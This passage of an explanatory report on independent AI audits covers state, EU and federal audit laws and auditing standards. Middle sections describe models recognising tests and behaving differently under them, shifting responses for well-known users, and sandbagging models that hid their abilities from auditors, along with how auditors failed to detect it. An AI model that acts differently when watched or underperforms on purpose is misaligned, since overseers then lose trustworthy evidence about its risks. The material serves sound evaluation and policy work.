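- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another incident
- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) offers a way to judge how much those exclusions matter. It traces an incident back through a chain of causes, including how developers trained and designed the agent, the circumstances and inputs that triggered the incident, and the agent's own errors of understanding or judgement. METR could examine the circumstances and the agents' reasoning in detail, but not the training. Its report can therefore describe what the agents did and how they justified it, but cannot explain why OpenAI's agents were inclined to do it.

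The investigators had good access within those limits. They read unredacted transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also closed to its own researchers. They took no payment but accepted computing credits they valued at about $400,000.

AI agents did much of the team's analysis, which was another weakness because they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that its own agents had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. It also found that they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, so its account may be too charitable.

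OpenAI agreed that METR and Redwood could always describe the general scope and terms of the work, but it could redact any other non-public information. For example, it limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers who trust METR can use that statement to judge how far to trust the redacted version.

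METR also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after a future incident. It wrote that this concern had affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. A legal right of access would have given METR less reason to worry about future invitations, and would do the same for the embedded evaluators who now work inside some companies by agreement.

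### When the model behaves differently under test

An auditor can have genuine evidence from the right system and still reach a wrong conclusion, because the model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". Cen and Alur say one advantage of black-box audits is that their results reflect how a system behaves in practice. Evaluation awareness undermines that advantage, because the behaviour recorded in a test may differ from the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

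A short calculation shows how large the error can be. Let *r* be the share of test requests that the model recognises as tests. The failure rate the auditor measures is

measured rate = *r* × failure rate when it recognises a test + (1 − *r*) × failure rate in ordinary use

Suppose Pellam's chatbot gives dangerous answers to 5 percent of dangerous requests in ordinary use, but recognises 60 percent of the auditor's requests as tests and always answers those safely. The auditor will measure 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 percent, or 2 percent. If the limit is 3 percent, the chatbot passes when it should fail. Sending ten times as many requests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 2 percent instead of 5.

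Leading models could already recognise many tests in 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets in which the models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real use. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic's system card reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. The model told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

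Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters for evaluation awareness, measured by whether a model's internal activity differs between tests and real use. They found that it grew with model size along a power law, so each doubling in size multiplies it by about the same factor. Internal activity can differ without changing how a model behaves, so the finding doesn't show that larger models cheat more.

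Auditors often read a model's written reasoning to see whether it mentions being tested. Anthropic found such mentions in some runs of its automated audits and chose its main case studies from transcripts without them. It acknowledged that this precaution is far from conclusive, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

### Does it matter who is asking?

In August 2026, the non-profit research lab Transluce published a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues on whether models respond differently to particular people. They gave Anthropic's Claude models 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary members of the public. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity. Claude had to predict what it would do in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chances of answering hard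 questions correctly, grade other answers, and handle borderline harmful requests.

When the user appeared to be a well-known person in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve a hard problem. It also gave slightly lower grades. Some individuals produced much larger shifts. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own predictions fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious.

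The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. When she was the user, 22 of the models reported less confidence in their own behaviour, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. The researchers chose her because she had produced one of the largest effects on Claude, so other people may have larger effects on other models. In a full run on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, she ranked only 45th of the 280.

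In the main experiment, Claude's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in only 1.5 percent of trials and the user's identity in only 0.84 percent. Across model families, such mentions have mostly become rarer in newer versions, but the shifts in behaviour have persisted. An auditor who relied on reading the reasoning would miss nearly all of these shifts.

Zhong and colleagues don't consider the shifts they measured obviously harmful, and a model can recognise a person without recognising that it is being tested. Still, many safety tests use invented names and companies, so they could miss behaviour that appears only with real people. And if a well-known safety researcher runs the audit under her own name, the model may behave slightly differently than it does for Pellam's customers.

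### Models that hide what they can do

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would be the most serious form of this problem, because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect it. A red team prepared five models, two trained to hide abilities during tests and three with harmless oddities that might make them look suspicious. A second team had to work out which models were hiding abilities.

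After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones as sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, still fewer than they could expect from tossing a coin. A test with one team and five models can't establish how often auditors would fail in general, and the red team had built these models to fool them. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a model's poor score as proof that it is incapable.

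Training was more useful for measuring what a model can do. When the auditors trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question, its full ability returned every time. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was a poor way to tell the two apart. But an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can train it first and then test it, without deciding whether it was sandbagging. A model that started sandbagging on its own might resist this training better than the ones in the game. This method also requires permission to fine-tune the model, which auditors don't get with the mostly black-box access of the lowest AI Assurance Level.

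## Which laws require audits, and which require red-teaming?

No American law in force in December 2026 requires a frontier developer to undergo an independent safety audit. Illinois has enacted the first law that will require one, starting in January 2028. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, though they may do the testing themselves. California and New York require developers to publish information about safety but not to let anyone audit it.

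| Law | What a developer must do | Who does the checking | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo a yearly audit of compliance | An independent third party | January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Complete a conformity assessment before sale | Usually the provider | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | The developer, with outsiders under a voluntary code | August 2025 |
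| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and reports; report incidents | No required auditor | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | No required auditor | January 2027 |

New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, and the EU Digital Services Act requires audits of large online platforms. These older laws are not aimed at frontier models.

### The Illinois audit

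Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, and whistleblower protections apply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the safety framework and audit requirements begin a year later.

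The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", which is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. That count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. Suppose Pellam, the fictional developer, has trained such a model and its revenue first passes $500 million in 2028. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty begins 90 days later. A company that trained an equally powerful model but sold nothing would be exempt, unless its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue.

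The Illinois Act deals only with catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The audit would cover Pellam's biological-weapons filter, but almost certainly not the risk that its email assistant leaks a hospital's documents.

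### What the Illinois auditor must decide

Each large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and regularly send summaries of any assessments of internal-use risks to the state.

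The auditor's main task is to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these duties. If there were material deviations, the auditor describes and explains them and recommends improvements to the developer's compliance procedures. The report must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The lead auditor signs it, lists everyone who took part, and discloses the methods used and any conflicts of interest. The audit does not cover the law's separate requirement that developers report serious incidents within 72 hours.

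The auditor checks compliance once a year and does not approve each model before release. If Pellam launches a model in February 2028 and its auditor reports in December, customers will already have used the model for ten months. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first published reports may appear well after January 2028. But the framework must address decisions to use a model extensively inside the company as well as decisions to release it. An auditor could therefore examine how Pellam handled a model its customers never saw, which a check at launch would miss.

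Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI helped shape the bill but sees a gap in it. A company could keep every promise in its framework, he said, and the model could be "still a risky thing to have out in the world" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Suppose Pellam's framework allows a release if the filter blocks 90 percent of dangerous requests, and the filter blocks 92 percent. The auditor can confirm that Pellam kept its promise, but the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 90 percent was good enough.

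The penalties may make this worse, because a developer that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. It also faces some pressure not to, because the framework is public and the developer must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

### Independence, access and publication

A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make the fee depend on the result. But it still chooses and pays its own auditor, much as the control factories in Gujarat did, and it never has to change auditors. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the rule would exclude a firm like Accenture, which is a large customer of Anthropic but may own no part of it.

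The auditor must receive all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. What auditors insist is necessary will probably determine whether "materials" includes the model itself or time with the engineers. An auditor given only documents could not do most of the filter testing that Pellam's auditor did.

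Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a short summary of the findings on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer can redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It can apply the same redactions if state officials request the report, so no one outside the developer and its auditor is guaranteed to see the full version.

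### What a violation costs

Only the Illinois attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer faces these penalties if it skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or doesn't follow its own framework. People harmed by a model can't sue under this law, though they may have claims under other laws.

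A skipped audit is easy to detect, because the report would be missing from the website. In the earlier deterrence model, the chance of detection is therefore close to 100 percent, and the expected fine for a first offence is at most about $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers, and no more than an audit at the second AI Assurance Level might cost, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate. The fine alone gives a company little financial reason to pay for an audit that deep, so most of the pressure would have to come from customers, investors and the prospect of a public lawsuit.

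An honest audit also creates a legal risk for the company that pays for it. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between a developer's policies and its practice, and that opponents could use the findings in court. It advises companies to review how legal privilege applies to the audit. This is ordinary legal advice, but a company that claimed privilege over too many documents could leave its auditor with few to examine.

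### Rules for auditors in California and Virginia

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), creates a category of auditor called an independent verification organisation. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating these organisations and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, can manage conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency.

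SB 813 does not require anyone to engage such an organisation, or undergo an audit, to develop or operate AI in California. It could still give developers a reason to volunteer, because in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. Pellam could show a jury its audit report, and the jury could still find Pellam careless. This protection is much weaker than the broad legal shield that Brundage and colleagues warned against.

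The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of auditors, which the agency must open by 1 January 2029, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, unregistered people may not offer, sell or conduct covered audits. SB 813 defines these as audits that assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so the ban probably would not apply to academic bias tests or most red-teaming.

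Registered auditors in California must turn down a job if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This rule is broader than the one in Illinois and would be easier to apply to an auditor that is also a major customer. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after an audit, but the legislature dropped that restriction. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so Pellam's auditor could start discussing a job there within days of signing the report.

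Virginia is at an earlier stage. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend legislation. The group, which campaigns for such measures, expects lawmakers to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

Illinois's first audits can begin on the day California's criteria for auditors are due, a year before California has to open its register. Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it doesn't license them or set up a body to inspect their work, so for at least the first year developers will largely decide which auditors are competent.

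### Disclosure without an audit

California's main frontier AI law is SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains that covered developers must publish a frontier AI framework, publish a report before making a new model available, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), the law also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties.

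New York's governor signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act closely resembles the Illinois law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and maximum fines. The main difference is that it does not require an audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* indicates that advocates wanted third-party oversight in both earlier laws, but neither final version included it.

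These laws are binding. New York prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. But violations can be hard to detect. If Pellam's framework requires approval before anyone changes a filter, and a manager approves a change eleven days late, the public report need not show it. New York officials would have to learn of it from an employee, an incident or an investigation, whereas an Illinois auditor might find it in the records.

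*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, defends starting this way. It says lawmakers who act too early may lock in ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence about risks that can guide later laws, with public bodies checking companies' claims. The report still concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI.

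None of the three states clearly requires red-teaming. Illinois and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and to summarise how much outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model. A company could meet the second requirement by truthfully reporting that no outsiders took part.

### Conformity checks and adversarial testing in the EU

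The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to complete a conformity assessment before sale. This assessment establishes whether the system meets the act's requirements. Cooley notes that providers must also maintain technical documentation and risk management procedures, and monitor the system after it goes on sale.

Under Article 43, providers assess their own systems for most of the uses the act lists, including hiring. An independent organisation, known as a notified body, must assess some biometric systems. AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's approval process, which often involves an outsider. If Pellam sold a hiring tool in Europe, its own staff could examine it, sign a declaration that it complied and put it on the market. This check would happen before the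 sale, whereas in Illinois the check will be independent but may come months after a release.

These duties were originally due to begin in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The latest dates in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

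General-purpose models with systemic risk come under Article 55 instead. Their developers must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, to find and reduce systemic risks. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Article 55 makes red-teaming a legal requirement, but it doesn't set a minimum number of testers or hours, or require any testers to come from outside the company.

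The expectation of outside testing comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply. Signatories agree to use independent external evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Developers that don't sign can try to show compliance in another way. The Commission may also choose to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which is closer to an audit than anything the developer must arrange.

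Vietnam goes further for systems it considers high-risk. According to Cooley, its AI law requires conformity assessments, audits and independent testing before deployment and again after significant changes. Like the EU's rules for high-risk systems, these requirements depend on how a system is used rather than how powerful its underlying model is.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how the checking would work:

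- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, relies partly on private auditors. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that it would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. Transformer's account of the revised bill is that it sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
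- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harms that their models cause. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Only the MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Pellam would need the regulator's decision before launch, so a slow or understaffed agency could delay a safe product as easily as a dangerous one. Under the SAFE AI Act, the evaluators would be government officials, so a company could not dismiss them after a bad report, as it can with the current embedded evaluators. If the FRONTIER Act required audits without binding safety standards, auditors would presumably have to judge each company against its own promises, and Wisor's criticism of the Illinois law would also apply to the FRONTIER Act.

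Transformer reported that none of the proposals would override stronger state laws. Illinois will let developers comply with a federal law instead of its own only if that law requires third-party audits that are at least as strict. A federal law that required only disclosure would not exempt developers from the Illinois audit.

### The arguments over mandates

Supporters of mandatory audits, such as the Transparency Coalition, often compare them to audits of company accounts. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) is more cautious, describing possible benefits of outside assessment but warning that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

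TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, based its objection in Illinois on that difficulty. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a legislative committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The law partly avoids this by having auditors assess whether a company complied with specified duties, which is a narrower task than judging whether its models are safe. But auditors will still need judgement to decide what counts as substantial compliance.

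If lawmakers required auditors to decide whether a model was safe enough, they would address Wisor's objection but strengthen TechNet's, because the auditors' decisions would be far more subjective. Agreed standards would help with both problems. Until they exist, a narrow compliance audit is easier to defend.

A second dispute is about whether the states or the federal government should act. Large developers told Illinois lawmakers that they would prefer one federal framework to a patchwork of state rules. Pritzker replied that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote California's SB 813, said much the same in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calling Washington "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier models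 than for other uses of AI, because Illinois and New York copied most of the same provisions. Dougherty reports that lawmakers estimate these two states and California make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, so developers are likely to follow the rules everywhere.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and OpenAI has backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its audits. Some critics treat such support as a warning sign. In November, Anthropic's chief executive published a plan for federal legislation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to serve its own interests, for example by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals.

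As an argument about cost, this charge doesn't fit Illinois's audit requirement well. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit would cost a company just above that threshold about 0.1 percent of its revenue. The charge is stronger against rules that require approval before release, because a delay of several months could hurt a new company much more than an established one with other products to sell.

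Large developers can also benefit from a mandate that requires little change from them. New York's legislature noted in the RAISE Act that the major developers had already adopted frontier AI frameworks voluntarily, so a law that requires frameworks changes less for them than for a newcomer. Large developers may have supported the Illinois audit because they believe in it, expect to pass, or prefer it to a stricter one. Better evidence of capture would be a developer's influence over details such as who may audit, what counts as a conflict of interest and how much the developer can redact. California's working groups, whose members include AI companies' engineers, will soon settle some of those details.

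## What standards tell auditors how to work?

Illinois requires the auditors of large AI developers to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the name of a rulebook that the accountants' professional body maintains for audits of financial statements. An auditor can use it to confirm a bank balance, but not to test a biological-weapons filter. Bramwell (2026) complained in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law "describes a profession that does not exist".

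An early version of the bill was even vaguer. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, said he saw nothing in it to stop "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Lawmakers then amended the bill, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that auditors must now have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety. This requirement still doesn't settle how they should carry out an audit.

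An auditor can assemble part of a method from existing standards, which are of four kinds.

| Kind of standard | Examples | What it covers | What it leaves open for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the developer | ISO/IEC 42001, NIST AI Risk Management Framework | How a company manages the risks of its AI | How much risk is acceptable |
| For conducting an audit | ISO 19011, ISAE 3000, internal-audit standards | Planning, evidence, independence and conclusions | Which tests to run and what result is good enough |
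| For certifiers and testers | ISO/IEC 42006, ISO/IEC 17025 | The competence of organisations that certify or test | Which tests of a frontier model are valid |
| For reporting | ISAE 3000's reporting rules, audit cards | What a report must contain | Whether the evidence behind it is any good |

### Standards for the developer

ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. The organisation decides which activities the system covers, assigns responsibilities, and assesses risks and effects on people. It then chooses controls from a list of 38, and must justify any it leaves out, but can also add its own. Afterwards it monitors the results and audits itself, and its senior managers review the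 findings. An organisation that meets the requirements can obtain a certificate.

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute, is voluntary and does not lead to certification. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (identify the context and risks), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). NIST added a supplement on generative AI in 2024. The framework explicitly lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

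An auditor could use either document to look for gaps at Pellam. For example, both would give the auditor grounds to object if nobody at Pellam is responsible for the filter on the drug company's version of its model. But neither document sets a minimum block rate for the filter.

### Why a certificate doesn't show that a model is safe

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same limitation as the Illinois audit, because a company can follow its own rules and still release a dangerous model. If Pellam's managers approve a 90 percent block rate in writing, and staff test the filter every month and investigate any drop, Pellam could be certified even though its filter lets through one dangerous request in ten. The certifier checks that Pellam has a sensible process for setting an acceptable block rate and follows it, but would not normally write 1,000 new requests and send them to the model.

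Pellam also chooses the scope of the system. A certificate for its public products need not cover the unfiltered model that its own staff use. Certificates of this type usually last three years, with a shorter check each year, and Pellam might release half a dozen models in that time.

A certificate still has some value to an auditor because a well-run management system can justify a lower estimate of control risk, the part of the audit-risk formula that measures the chance that the company's own controls fail. If Pellam's auditor lowered that estimate from 0.5 to 0.4 because of the certificate, it could accept tests that miss 15.6 percent of the remaining problems instead of 12.5 percent. The auditor could then do slightly less testing, but most of the work would remain.

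*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which adapts assurance methods from accounting, provides a scoring guide with separate grades for the process a company followed and the quality of the outcomes. Pellam could therefore get a high mark for its paperwork and a low one for its filter.

### Standards for conducting an audit

ISO 19011 gives guidance on auditing management systems of all kinds. It covers how to plan a programme of audits, gather evidence and judge auditors' competence. It is useful for interviews and document reviews, but it is written for auditors who already have a list of requirements to check the evidence against.

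Accountants use ISAE 3000 to give assurance on something other than past financial statements, such as a company's carbon emissions. It is probably the most useful of these documents for an AI audit, because the accountant must first decide whether the criteria are suitable. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different competent people who applied them to the same facts would reach much the same result.

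The claim "Our safeguards are robust" fails that test. "The filter blocks at least 99 percent of requests in this defined class" passes, but might be incomplete if the class leaves out requests spread over several messages. The Illinois criterion, substantial compliance with a detailed list of duties, falls somewhere in between.

ISAE 3000 also lets an accounting firm bring in outside experts, but the firm keeps full responsibility for the conclusion. A firm that knows little about biology could hire specialists to attack Pellam's filter, though it would need to understand their work well enough to rely on it. The firm must also follow ethical and quality-control rules at least as demanding as the accounting profession's, and a small AI evaluator may find it hard to meet that requirement.

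The latest professional standards for internal auditors took effect in January 2025. They require the head of internal audit to report to the board, and an outsider to assess the department at least every five years. An internal audit would not meet Illinois's requirement for a third-party auditor, but it can give that auditor better records to start from.

### Who checks the certifiers and testers

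ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems. National accreditation bodies can check certifiers against it, as they already do for information security certifiers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" in response to a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to hire auditors. Accreditation is one answer, and Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance.

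But accreditation to certify management systems doesn't show that a firm can test a frontier model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) finds that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators exist yet. Europe has the same problem, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop held to discuss it.

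Kalkar and colleagues want AI evaluators to undergo proficiency testing, as forensic laboratories do. In forensics, an outside body gives examiners samples for which it already knows the correct results, sometimes mixed into routine casework so that the examiners can't tell which cases are tests. ISO/IEC 17043 sets rules for organisations that run such schemes. For AI, an accrediting body could slip an AuditBench model with a planted behaviour into an evaluator's ordinary work and see whether the evaluator finds it.

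A skilled evaluator can still use a method that doesn't work, so ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, treats the validity of a method separately from the competence of the people using it. Kalkar and colleagues note that US drug regulators ask for data showing that a laboratory procedure suits its purpose, and that nuclear regulators compare computer predictions of a reactor's behaviour with experiments. There is little such evidence for AI evaluation methods, and even capable auditors did badly in the sandbagging experiment. Kalkar and colleagues think evaluators should have to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question. They also think approval should cover only defined kinds of work, so that an organisation approved to evaluate classroom tutors is not automatically approved to judge a model's hacking skills.

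### What a report should contain

Readers can't judge an audit if the report omits who did it and how. Staufer and colleagues proposed "audit cards" in 2025 as a standard way to supply that context. A card covers six subjects: the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the auditor's access and resources, the integrity of the process, and any review of the work. They found that existing evaluation reports mostly left out important details such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model.

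In Pellam's case, readers would learn from a card that the auditor tested two of the four versions, wrote the 1,000 requests without Pellam's involvement, and let Pellam comment on a draft, but not whether the requests were good.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that each report state an "evaluation boundary", which includes the model version, permitted uses, users, data, outside tools and anything left out of the review. The report should separate what passed, what failed and what the evaluator could not assess. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid result, so that a company gains nothing by withholding its records. An oversight body would receive the full report, which Illinois doesn't guarantee, and the public would get a statement in a fixed format.

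### Rules written for AI evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. It includes a checklist on matters such as financial control and conflicts of interest, and METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use it.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 has large gaps. The checklist question covers only evaluators who "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors, which misses people who have just left or are about to join. METR correctly answered "No" for its November assessment of Anthropic, even though one evaluator involved was discussing a job there. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

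AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly rule out control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor this November. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the rule on control would not prevent Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

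The criticism about evaluators' recent and future jobs is convincing, because medical journals long ago addressed this problem with disclosure rules that are easy to copy. Disclosure would not exclude anyone, whereas a ban on evaluators with past ties might exclude much of a very small profession.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September with more than 100 signatories, is stricter in some respects. It asks that:

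- evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the company, and keep full editorial control
- each company host several evaluating organisations, which can say publicly where they disagree
- evaluators be able to speak to the board without a filter and publish their findings, subject to a redaction process with a time limit
- companies not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and funding continue regardless of them
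- evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to customers' sensitive data.

Accenture would presumably fail the first condition because it is a major customer of Anthropic. However, the letter is not binding, and several signatories run organisations that could be hired as evaluators.

A contract can make such terms enforceable. Charnock and colleagues say it should cover access, the handling of sensitive information, independence, and legal protection for the evaluator. They warn that neither side can foresee every kind of access an evaluator will need, so the contract also needs a procedure for adding more.

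The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Bogen and O'Shaughnessy, 2026) sets out eight factors that third-party assessment needs to be effective. It warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Kalkar and colleagues cite Bogen and O'Shaughnessy's concern that evaluators and AI companies' staff share friends and ideas, which could produce a "monoculture". A standard written by this group could easily have the same blind spots.

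Governments have also begun to issue guidance. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, offers guidance to third-party evaluators on behalf of ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU. It is the network's first such document. UK AISI, the British member, expects agreed practices to make evaluations easier to compare.

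### Standards for red-teaming

Computer security has had written procedures for adversarial testing since at least 2008, when NIST published SP 800-115. It divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, and includes a template for the rules of engagement.

In the Bank of England's CBEST scheme, launched in 2014, specialists first study which criminals or governments are likely to attack a particular bank, and how. Testers then use those methods against the bank's live systems while regulators follow the exercise. The European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework works similarly. Since January 2025, EU law has required selected financial firms to undergo such tests, generally every three years.

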